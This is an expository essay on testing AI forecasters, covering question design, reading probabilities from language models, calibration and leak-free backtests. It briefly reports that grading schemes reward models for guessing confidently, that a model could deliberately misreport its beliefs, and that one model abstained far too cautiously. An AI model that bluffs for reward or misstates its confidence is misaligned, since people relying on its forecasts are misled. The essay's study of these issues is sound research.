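Even a precisely worded question may not test what its writer had in mind. *best practices*, a guide to writing forecasting questions, adapts an example from Tetlock's project about whether an incident in the South China Sea would cause loss of life by 2018. The writer was thinking of a military clash, but a battleship that accidentally ran over a fishing boat would also count.

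Tetlock addressed the trade-off by asking clusters of small questions that each bear on a large one. A cluster on whether China is becoming more aggressive might include questions about a clash with Japan over disputed islands, moves against the Philippines at the Second Thomas Shoal, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. No single answer would settle the matter, but each should shift the debate a little.

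Treating related events as independent evidence can make an analyst overconfident. Suppose she gives a 50% probability to the view that China is becoming more aggressive, and thinks each of six incidents is 1.5 times as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong. If all six happen, and they are linked only through China's intentions, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, which raises her probability to 92%. But if all six followed from one naval commander's decision, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and her probability should rise only to about 60%.

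Margaret Levi, who attended the class, raised the related objection that each incident might be a brief response to something local, and that together they might not add up to a more aggressive China. Tetlock agreed that the small answers don't necessarily imply a big decision, and claimed only that they shift the probabilities one way or the other. This defence is reasonable, but the tournament can grade only the six forecasts, not the factor of 1.5 or the assumption of independence, which determine what the forecasts imply about China.

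Tetlock suggested that rival commentators nominate questions and say beforehand how far each answer would change their minds. In the most ambitious version, two camps, such as Keynesians and supporters of austerity, would each write ten or twenty questions that they expected to answer better than their opponents. A camp would win by doing better on both lists. Each camp would have a reason to choose its questions carefully, since losing on its own list would make it look foolish. But a cautious camp could still fill its list with safe questions that hardly test its theory. Tetlock also doubted that famous pundits would take part, because their fans already expect them to win, so they could lose standing but not gain any.

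Drazen Prelec of MIT, who worked with Tetlock's team, suggested another option, which was to have forecasters predict whether a panel of experts would conclude, at the end of 2016, that Russia had become more aggressive than it was in 2015. This keeps the large question and sets a date for answering it. But it brings back the raters whom forecasting was supposed to make unnecessary, along with whatever values shape their idea of aggression.

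### What an answer is worth

If someone has a specific decision to make, relevance can be calculated. The value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves if a question is answered first:

value of information = Σₐ P(a) × max_d E[payoff | d, a] − max_d E[payoff | d].

Here a stands for each possible answer and d for each available choice. The first term is the expected payoff for someone who learns the answer and then makes the best choice. The second is the expected payoff of the best choice made without knowing the answer.

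Suppose a company is considering a project that will gain 100 if demand holds up and lose 60 if it doesn't, with even odds. Dropping the project costs nothing. Without further information, going ahead has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, so the company should go ahead. If it can first learn whether demand will hold up, it will go ahead only when the answer is yes, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Answering the question is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30, which is the most the company should pay for it.

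A second question is whether the company's main rival will change its logo this year. The odds are again even, but the company would do the same thing whatever the answer, so the question is worth 0. The two questions still test a forecaster equally well. Both have a base uncertainty of 0.25, and someone equally well informed about demand and logos can expect the same Brier score on each. A benchmark made up entirely of logo questions could still rank forecasters well.

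Real forecasts rarely remove all uncertainty, so they are worth less than knowing the answer. Here, going ahead has a positive expected payoff whenever the chance that demand holds up is above 37.5%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 60% half the time and 40% the other half has an expected Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but her forecasts are worth nothing to the company because it goes ahead either way. Another calibrated forecaster says 80% or 20% equally often and has an expected Brier score of 0.16. When he says 20%, the company drops the project. This raises its expected payoff to 0.5 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60) = 34, so his forecasts are worth 14.

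Forecasting practitioners have run into the same problem. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that decision makers struggle to use the probability of one outcome on its own, and that these probabilities are more useful to academics who study accuracy. Decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. De Neufville, who has been working with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI could help because it can answer many such questions cheaply. That seems right, though someone still has to work out which alternatives to ask about.

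### Ending colds or halving them

Turning a problem into a forecasting question can change the problem. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes Scott Alexander's trial of an AI forecaster in July 2026. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander wanted to know its chances of success. Since forecasters need precise questions, he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040.

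The system, made by the startup FutureSearch, took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Its answer for the United States was 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she resolved an ambiguity in the wording. (One such ambiguity, which Alexander mentions later, is whether to count colds or people who catch them.)

The three answers agree closely, but they all answer the reworded question, which differs from the original in at least three ways. We can't tell from their agreement whether the rewording was a good one.

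First, the question is about halving respiratory infections, while the philanthropists' goal is to end them. A 40% fall would count as a failure, even though it would prevent a great deal of illness.

It also removed the project from the question, which would therefore resolve yes even if colds halved because of a vaccine from an unrelated laboratory. If the forecast is right, the chance that the project itself will halve colds by 2040 is at most 7%.

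Finally, it didn't address whether to fund the project. FutureSearch's system estimated the project's budget at under $500 million. If spending $500 million bought a 7% chance of halving colds, it would be worthwhile as long as success was worth more than about $7.1 billion. So a donor could accept the forecast and still think the project was an excellent bet. To decide, the donor would need to know how much the money changed the odds and how much good a partial success would do.

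According to the system's answer, the outcome might also be impossible to measure. The United States doesn't routinely track colds across the whole population, and the pandemic distorted the figures from 2020 to 2026 that would serve as a baseline. The question could therefore go without a proper resolution. The 7% is also harder to interpret, because the answer included measurement among the project's hurdles. The number seems to combine the chance that colds will halve with the chance that anyone will be able to prove it. A tournament forecaster should combine them, since only a verified fall would count, but someone who simply wants fewer colds cares about the chance that colds will halve.

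The system usefully suggested asking about a 25% reduction by 2035 instead, or ranking nasal sprays, vaccines and air cleaning by their likely impact. The ranking is probably closer to what a funder needs. But neither the suggestions nor the warning will count when someone scores the forecast in 2040.

Alexander gives another example of a precise question that can mislead. Suppose a Democratic strategist asks for the party's chance of winning the presidency if it nominates Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and its chance if it nominates Gavin Newsom. A forecaster might reason that Democrats would nominate a socialist only during an economic crisis, which voters would blame on the Republicans. It could say 90% for Ocasio-Cortez and 50% for Newsom, even if Newsom would do better under any given conditions. Both numbers would correctly answer the literal question, but they would combine the effect of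 the nomination with the evidence it provides about the economy.

One advantage of AI forecasters, Alexander argues, is that users can ask them for the causal answer. FutureSearch added this feature after seeing a draft of his article. A strategist choosing between two candidates then gets a more relevant answer but cannot check it, because only one candidate can be nominated and nobody will see how the other would have done.

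### Scoring questions by how much they change a belief

Few researchers have tried to measure the quality of questions directly. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts for events that would change their minds about a larger question. A conditional tree starts with that "ultimate question" and branches into earlier events that would make its answer more or less likely. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

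The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly shift their estimate, usually at three successive dates before 2100. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. A team of writers then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions and checked each for ways it could resolve yes or no while missing the expert's point.

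Eight superforecasters rated the questions by estimating how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues call the result "value of information", but it measures the expected change in a belief, not the expected improvement in a decision. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%. An event with a 20% chance would raise it to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. The average size of the change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. An event that would raise the risk to 90% but has only a 0.1% chance changes it by an average of about 0.16 points, so it makes a much worse question.

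The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Learning the answer to the best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, would be expected to reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by 6.34%, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

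This is promising evidence that asking experts what would change their minds leads to better questions, but the interviews alone do not account for the factor of nine. The researchers had already screened the 75 questions, whereas they chose the platform questions for popularity. As a check, they included two questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the screening. These averaged 0.14%, hardly better than the platform questions' 0.12%.

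The screening was unreliable because the superforecasters spent only about a minute on each question. It eliminated the question about large-scale deaths, but the researchers later added it back, and it then ranked first.

The ratings also depended heavily on who gave them. One question was whether, by 2070, no highly capable AI system would have passed tests of alignment, which roughly means doing what people intend. A small group of experts who were worried about AI expected the answer to remove 14.71% of their uncertainty, while the more sceptical superforecasters expected it to remove 0.37%. Both groups could be reporting their beliefs accurately. A question's score therefore measures its value to the person rating it, and someone who understands the subject poorly might give high scores to useless questions.

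It is also too early to know whether the raters would change their minds as much as they said. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this once questions begin to resolve in 2030. Metaculus has opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasting, in a series that ends in 2100.

Even with a perfect measure of belief change, we could pick the wrong questions for a decision. In the company example, a report that moves the chance of strong demand from 50% to either 40% or 60% changes the company's belief but not its choice. McCaslin and colleagues recognise that the whole tree depends on an ultimate question that bears on present policy. If extinction by 2100 is the wrong outcome to focus on, we won't be able to tell from the scores of the questions below it.

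### Letting AI write the questions

Conditional trees take a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden wants AI-written questions for a different purpose, testing and training AI systems. Logo questions are good enough for that.

FutureSearch has built a system that writes forecasting questions. The company reports that these questions resolved normally more often than those on Metaculus, and that more capable models scored better on them. Both properties are useful in a test, but neither shows that anyone needed the answers. The company acknowledges that it designed the system to favour questions that resolve, and that the average Metaculus question is probably more interesting.

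In 2026 a researcher at FutureSearch tried to adapt the system to produce questions that would inform people's decisions. The researcher wrote twelve large questions about AI strategy. AI models broke these into smaller questions and then into forecastable ones, and the researcher picked the best three for each of the twelve. Another model planned research on the 36 questions, and AI agents did that research and made forecasts for five of them.

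The researcher gave the models 9 out of 10 for identifying important questions but 6.5 for turning them into forecastable ones, and described the scores as very rough. One would expect this gap, given the trade-off between rigor and relevance. For example, one large question asked whether international cooperation would lead to effective monitoring of dangerous AI. A model replaced this with the question of whether the United States and China would set up a joint working group on verification by the end of 2027, which could happen without leading to any monitoring. Other questions referred to outdated models or had deadlines too early to be interesting.

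Google's Gemini made the most revealing error on one of the twelve questions, which was whether AI that can work out what is ethically best in the long term would arrive before AI that could transform the world. Gemini confused the first kind of AI with aligned AI. An AI system might follow instructions faithfully and still be bad at ethics, so Gemini's smaller questions were about the wrong subject. The researcher had to steer it towards topics such as philosophy, and even then it covered them too little. A forecasting score would not have revealed this error, because the smaller questions could all have resolved cleanly and an accurate forecaster would have done well on them.

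The experiment shows that AI can already help break down a large question that someone supplies. It is weak evidence of anything more, because the same person wrote the large questions, selected the best results and marked them, and hoped to raise funding for further work. The experiment also did not test whether the models would have noticed an important question that this person had left out.

*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a pipeline that needs less human input. It generates questions from research papers and filters them for importance, tractability, neglectedness and urgency before producing forecasts. This usefully makes the priorities explicit, but the way a question resolves doesn't show whether it was important. Because the questions come from existing papers, the pipeline is also likely to miss problems that researchers have overlooked.

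Comparing lists of questions can reveal some of these gaps. A member of the FRI team looked for 31 of the alignment ideas from the expert interviews among 265 questions, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Only two of the ideas were fully or mostly covered, twelve were partly covered, twelve were mostly missing and five were missing altogether. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends that individuals do something similar by looking at the events in someone else's tree and asking whether their own model should include them.

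Comparing an AI system's list of questions with other advisers' lists could give the system some credit for questions that the others missed, though someone would still have to judge whether those questions were worth asking. The comparison can't reveal a question that is missing from every list. If everyone advising a hospital assumes that the problem is a shortage of beds, comparing their questions won't raise the possibility that the hospital has too few nurses.

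## Getting a probability out of a language model

Once the organisers have their questions, they need a probability from the AI system for each one. Human forecasters type theirs in, but a tester can get at least four different numbers from a language model that could be taken as its credence, and the model's score depends on which one the tester uses.

### Four readings of one model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To read the *token probability*, a tester might ask "Will the bridge open before June? Answer Yes or No" and record the probability of "Yes" as the next token. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. The recorded number is the probability that the model writes "Yes" next, which is not quite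 the probability that the bridge opens. The model may also give some probability to tokens such as "yes" or "Probably", and the tester has to decide which of them to count. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the token probability is not useful, because "Yes" is almost certain to follow a paragraph that concludes the bridge will open.

*Verbalized confidence* is a probability that the model states in its answer, such as "80%". Anyone can get one by asking in a chat window. But the model generates this number like any other text, and nothing in the model's design forces it to match the token probabilities. The number can change with the wording of the request, and a model's stated probabilities can contradict one another. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) checked older models against equations that any consistent set of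 probabilities must satisfy, and found systematic errors like those people make.

A tester can also ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and count *how many answers agree*. This needs no special access but takes ten times as much compute. It measures how stable the answer is, which can differ greatly from how likely the event is. A model with a credence of 70% should answer "Yes" every time it has to pick one answer, so all ten answers can agree even when the model is far from certain. The tester can also increase agreement by turning the randomness down. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely gave contradictory answers to repeated questions that left no room for ambiguity or indifference. If they are as stable on forecasts, agreement will often be close to 100% whether the forecasts are right or wrong.

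*Decision-level uncertainty* is the uncertainty implied by what a model does. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the bridge opens before June. If the model buys at every price up to 60 cents and refuses above that, it acts as if the probability were 0.60. Choices to abstain or ask for help can reveal a probability in the same way. The tester needs only the model's outputs, but needs many of them and must make assumptions about the model's goals. A model that refuses the ticket at 65 cents may put the probability below 0.65, or it may be avoiding risk.

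Here is an invented example in which one model gives all four readings on the bridge question, and the bridge does open before June:

| Reading | What the tester observes | Probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | "Yes" has a 92% chance of coming next | 0.92 | 0.0064 |
| Verbalized confidence | The model writes "80%" | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Agreement between samples | 7 of 10 answers are "Yes" | 0.70 | 0.09 |
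| Decision-level uncertainty | The model buys the ticket at up to 60 cents | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The largest error is 25 times the smallest, though the model and the question are the same. If the bridge had opened late, the order would have been reversed, with an error of 0.8464 for the token probability and 0.36 for the ticket price, so the example doesn't favour any of the readings. A tester who reports "the model's Brier score" has to say which reading was scored, and should choose it before the questions resolve. Otherwise a developer could calculate all four scores and publish the best one.

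A model's token probabilities can differ from the confidence it states. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. They recorded the token probability of each answer, then asked the model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did.

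### Uncertainty about words and about the world

Suppose a model is asked ten times whether a bill will pass. Four answers are "The bill will pass", three are "Parliament will approve it" and three are "It will fail". The first two wordings mean the same thing, so 70% of the answers mean that the bill will pass. A common measure of spread is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each answer. It is 0 when all the answers are the same. In this example, entropy is 1.09 for the wordings and 0.61 for the meanings. Researchers call the second figure semantic entropy and use it to detect answers that a model has made up.

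Grouping answers by meaning removes the uncertainty about wording but leaves the uncertainty about what the model will say. A good model asked ten times for the chance that a fair coin lands heads will say "50%" every time, so the entropy of its answers is 0 even though heads and tails are equally likely. The same model might give ten different years when asked for the birth year of a minor poet, although that fact was settled long ago.

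A model's stated probability also varies with the reasoning it happens to write first. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities stated for a case. If a tester asks only once, the result therefore depends partly on which line of reasoning the model happened to write.

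### What training does to calibration

Researchers usually measure a language model's calibration by its expected calibration error (ECE). ECE averages the same gaps as the calibration part of the Brier score, but doesn't square them. Forecaster B in the earlier example was off by 0.1 in both groups, so B's ECE is 0.1.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that the token probabilities of large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The same year, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, and the stated confidence was reasonably calibrated. But in 2023, OpenAI reported that the training that made GPT-4 an assistant had worsened its calibration, raising the ECE from 0.007 to 0.074 on a set of exam-style questions. Tian and colleagues (2023) then found that for models with this kind of training, asking the model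 to state its confidence as a number often gave about half the calibration error of the token probabilities.

Token probabilities can still be a better measure of confidence than what a model verbalizes. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found that the token probabilities of two OpenAI models fell sharply on unfamiliar questions, which reduced their overconfidence, while their verbalized confidence stayed too high.

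Newer models have been overconfident too. A study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* found the problem in successive versions of several chatbots over two years. KalshiBench (2025) tested frontier models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. According to Li and colleagues, the models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than they would have by always forecasting the base rate.

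Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame part of this on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so developers who select for high scores will favor models that guess. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with probability p of being right then averages p − 3(1 − p) points by answering, which is more than zero only if p is above 75%.

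A forecasting test with a proper scoring rule doesn't reward bluffing in this way, but the models' earlier training may have rewarded it.

Developers can also reward calibration directly. Suppose a model gives an answer that has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of q. It earns one point if it is right, minus the Brier penalty on q. Its expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

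The expected reward is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability, p, that it is right. If the reward depended only on correctness, its expected value would be p whatever confidence the model stated, so training would do nothing to keep the stated confidence accurate.

Evidence that training for calibration makes better forecasters is still thin. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested two models trained to return calibrated probabilities, JEV 1.13.0 and StartLux-Decision 27B, on questions posed as of July 2026. Both scored close to a constant forecast of 50%. This result counts less against the training because neither model could search for news. Without search, even the best general model scored only 55 on an index where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. A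 well-calibrated forecaster who knows little about a question should stay close to the base rate, and a calibration reward can't supply the missing knowledge.

### Murphy's forecaster

Some forecasting systems don't use any of the four readings unchanged. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy built one called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which he describes in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). A language model, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro, researches each question in up to ten steps. After each step it writes down a probability, the main evidence on both sides and the questions still open. The system does this five times from scratch and combines the results.

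The system combines the probabilities from different runs by averaging the logarithms of their odds. If two runs give 90% and 50%, their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging the logarithms gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, where a plain average would give 70%. When the runs disagree a lot, the system also moves the result towards a more cautious starting point. Halving the log odds in this example would lower the 75% to about 63%.

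One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the probability fell to 5% after a first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when the model read about the president's executive order, and ended at 28% when the model found that the site used static map images. Across the five runs, the average was 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The site did not make the change, so the average was on the wrong side of 50%. Averaging still helps over many questions, because the Brier score of a plain average is always better than the average score of the separate runs, by exactly the variance of the runs (here about 0.2², or 0.04).

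Finally, the system corrects its probabilities using questions that have already resolved. If events given 90% have happened only 75% of the time, it learns to report a probability closer to 75%. This step, called Platt scaling, made a large difference to the weaker models. Before the correction, a simpler search agent scored about 12 points lower on the index just described when it ran on Kimi K2.5 than when it ran on Gemini. Afterwards the gap was about 5 points, so much of the apparent difference in forecasting ability came from how the two models used the probability scale.

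On 400 questions, the complete system significantly beat a baseline that used market prices and past frequencies without a language model. The corrections are useful to someone who only wants good forecasts, but they make the final score misleading as evidence of the underlying model's judgment, because they hide the overconfidence that a test of judgment should detect. The system also raises any submitted probability below 5% to 5% and lowers any above 95% to 95%. This limits the damage from a confident mistake, but it makes a 4% risk look the same as a 0.1% risk, and those can call for very different precautions.

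### Do models act on the confidence they state?

A model could state excellent probabilities and ignore them when it acts. Even if it uses them, the results depend on the rule that turns probabilities into actions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, measured how much this rule matters. Their trading system, Raven-Agent, had already made forecasts for markets on Polymarket. They kept the forecasts and prices fixed and compared five betting rules:

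| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Bet $10 whenever the forecast is above the market price | 58 | −10.7% |
| Make the same bets, but stake more when the gap is larger | 58 | −55.5% |
| Bet $10 when the gap is over five percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| Bet $10 on trades that pass a set of risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Make those 42 trades with stakes based on the Kelly formula | 42 | +15.9% |

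The Kelly formula gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the probability is right. For a contract that costs q and has a probability p of paying $1, the stake is (p − q)/(1 − q) of the trader's funds. In one case the system assigned a probability of 82% to an outcome priced at 34.6%, so the Kelly stake was 72.5% of its money. Raven-Agent bets a quarter of the Kelly stake because its probabilities might be wrong.

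The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than always saying 50%. The best trading rule still made money from them, but it made only 42 trades, some of them still unresolved, so the profit may not continue. When the researchers added 90 trades from an earlier period and bet $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, with a 95% interval from −4.5% to 16.1%. The experiment shows that the same forecasts can produce a large loss or a profit, depending on the trading rule. But all five rules were computer code, so it didn't test whether a language model would act on its own forecasts.

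To find that out, researchers have to let the model make decisions. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment turned out. They asked 16 separate questions about each case, including one for a numerical probability and 13 for a decision.

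Many of the decisions presented the same problem in three forms. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 33.3%, told that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. With a credence of z, the bet is worth taking if 2z is more than 1 − z, which means z is above one third. A model that acts on a single credence and maximizes its expected points should make the same choice in all three.

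The strongest models came close to this. For the best of them, the stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all of those answers combined. GPT-5.6 Terra also switched from one action to the other near the threshold it had been given, regardless of how the researchers phrased the problem. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the researchers described the choice as a bet.

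*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that doesn't require knowing the model's utility function. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If that group turns out to have the disease more often, the model's diagnoses contain information that its stated probability left out.

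Yamin and colleagues found that the model's action contained information about the true diagnosis beyond its stated probability in all four model settings they tested, on all four medical datasets. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. They point out that a model that passed their test could still be deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

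They also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If 40% of patients are over 50, and the risk is 30% for them and 5% for the rest, then the overall risk must be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. The models made substantial errors on checks like this, and those whose actions matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily do better. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even when they fail the coherence standard that Tetlock applied to his experts.

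Experiments on abstaining give more mixed results. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer a question only if its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise to ask a more knowledgeable model for help. Confidence strongly influenced the choice, but GPT-4o was far too cautious. At a threshold of 46%, it asked for help about half the time even when its confidence, measured from its token probabilities, was 80%. Gemma 3 27B did the opposite and hardly ever asked for help until the threshold passed 80%. The researchers had to try 20 rewordings of the instruction before choosing one that worked well. Using only the first version would have given a very different estimate of Gemma's uncertainty.

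The same study provides good evidence that Gemma's internal confidence drives its choice to answer or abstain. The researchers added a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the model's internal activity as it worked. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and on 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering even when mistakes carried heavy penalties, and lost much more than they would have if they had acted on their own stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests another reason to be cautious about stated confidence. Four models answered a question, rated their confidence and then decided whether to pass the answer on to a user. The rating was more closely related to whether the model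 would stand by its answer than to whether the answer was right.

Other results are more favourable. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose which experiments to run next, and the beliefs implied by their choices agreed well with the beliefs they stated. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet play money on their predictions. Qwen 3 Max Thinking generally bet more when it had a larger advantage, but it bet the minimum on every question in the first round of its second run.

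The gap between the confidence models state and the confidence they act on seems to be narrowing in the strongest models, at least for simple choices with clear payoffs. The models in the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues are also older than the best ones that Smolin and Wilder tested. But models still err in both directions, so a tester can't correct for the errors by assuming that models always act too boldly or always too cautiously.

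### Which reading to grade

How much a gap matters depends on who acts on the forecast. In the invented example, the model's stated probability that the bridge will open before June is 80%, but it bets as if the chance were 60%. Suppose a haulage company should book the new route if the chance is above 70%. A manager who reads the forecast will book it, but an AI agent built on the same model and acting on its own may not. A good Brier score for the model's stated probabilities is useful evidence for the manager, but the company can't use it to decide whether to let the agent make bookings.

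A gap between a model's stated probabilities and its bets doesn't always mean that the model has judged badly. It may have a sensible reason to avoid risk, or the tester may have misunderstood its aims. A model can also judge badly without a gap. If it gives a 95% probability to events that happen half the time, and bets accordingly, it will be consistent but will soon lose all its money.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes bringing decisions into the test with the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). BAS uses a model's confidence to determine whether to answer or abstain at many levels of risk, then adds up the results, much as the Brier score adds up the losses of users who weigh errors differently. It is a good test of whether people could rely on the model's confidence, but a company planning to let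 an agent act alone also needs to see what the agent chooses to do.

It would also need to follow the agent through a whole task, since most of these experiments involve a single decision. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of them were overconfident, and several frontier models became more so as they worked through tasks with many steps. A probability that was reasonable at the start of a long task may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent believes or does halfway through.

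## Running a fair test, and how AI forecasters do in 2026

A forecast score isn't evidence of judgment if the model could look up the answer. The surest way to prevent this is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, record the forecasts and wait for the outcomes. That can take months or years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Many researchers therefore use backtesting, which means asking about past events while trying to limit the model to what people knew at an earlier date.

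### Keeping the answers out of reach

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily answers can leak into a forecasting test. One way is through the model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when this data supposedly ends, to warn users about stale answers, but they don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. A 2024 version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Presidents Biden and Xi met in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date in November. They acknowledge that it could have guessed, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, because the developer can't have trained it on anything later.

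Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge come from before that date. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know.

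A model with a search tool can also find the answer online. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but websites often update a page without changing the date on it. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result dated 14 January mentioned the prize. The order of the results can also hint at later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently listed the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. A forecaster could suspect from that ranking that the institute was about to matter, even if every page on it was old.

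Sometimes the choice of questions gives the answer away. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest because it has resolved. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can deduce that the question resolved early because she died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for similar reasons.

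Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Nobody would have thought to ask in advance whether a body would turn up in a trash can on one block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Even simple classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions from the same dataset.

Early claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters relied mostly on backtests. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes one system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, before a calibration correction that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

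In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found a way to rerun a test without these leaks. In September 2026 they took 150 questions that were still open on Polymarket and Kalshi, searched for them on four commercial search services every two days, and stored the results. Once the questions had resolved, they had models forecast from the stored pages, which could not contain the outcomes because nobody knew them at the time. When they then repeated the searches with date filters on, the results effectively revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. Date filters can miss a page that has been updated without a change of date, such as a match preview that the website has rewritten as a match report.

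The stored pages also let researchers test how well a model finds evidence separately from how well it reasons about it. Giving a model pages from a different search service changed its Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the four models in the test. Metaculus compared eleven bots that ran the same model with different search set-ups and found no clear difference in their performance, but its margins of error were wide. If Tao and colleagues are right, a score measures a model and its search tool together, and a company that changes the tool should test again.

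### Sample size

Luck can decide the ranking even when no answers leak to the forecasters. Suppose the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over n independent questions, the 95% margin of error on the average gap is about 1.96 × 0.1/√n. With 64 questions the margin is 0.025, and reducing it to 0.003 takes about 4,300 questions.

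Claims about AI forecasters often depend on differences that small. The AIA Forecaster, another system covered in *AI Forecasting in 2026*, scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers also compared it with market prices in a live test of 64 questions, which they said were too few to separate the two. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) mentions an earlier live test in which twelve models showed no statistical difference from a human crowd, but the test had only 31 questions, enough to detect only a large difference.

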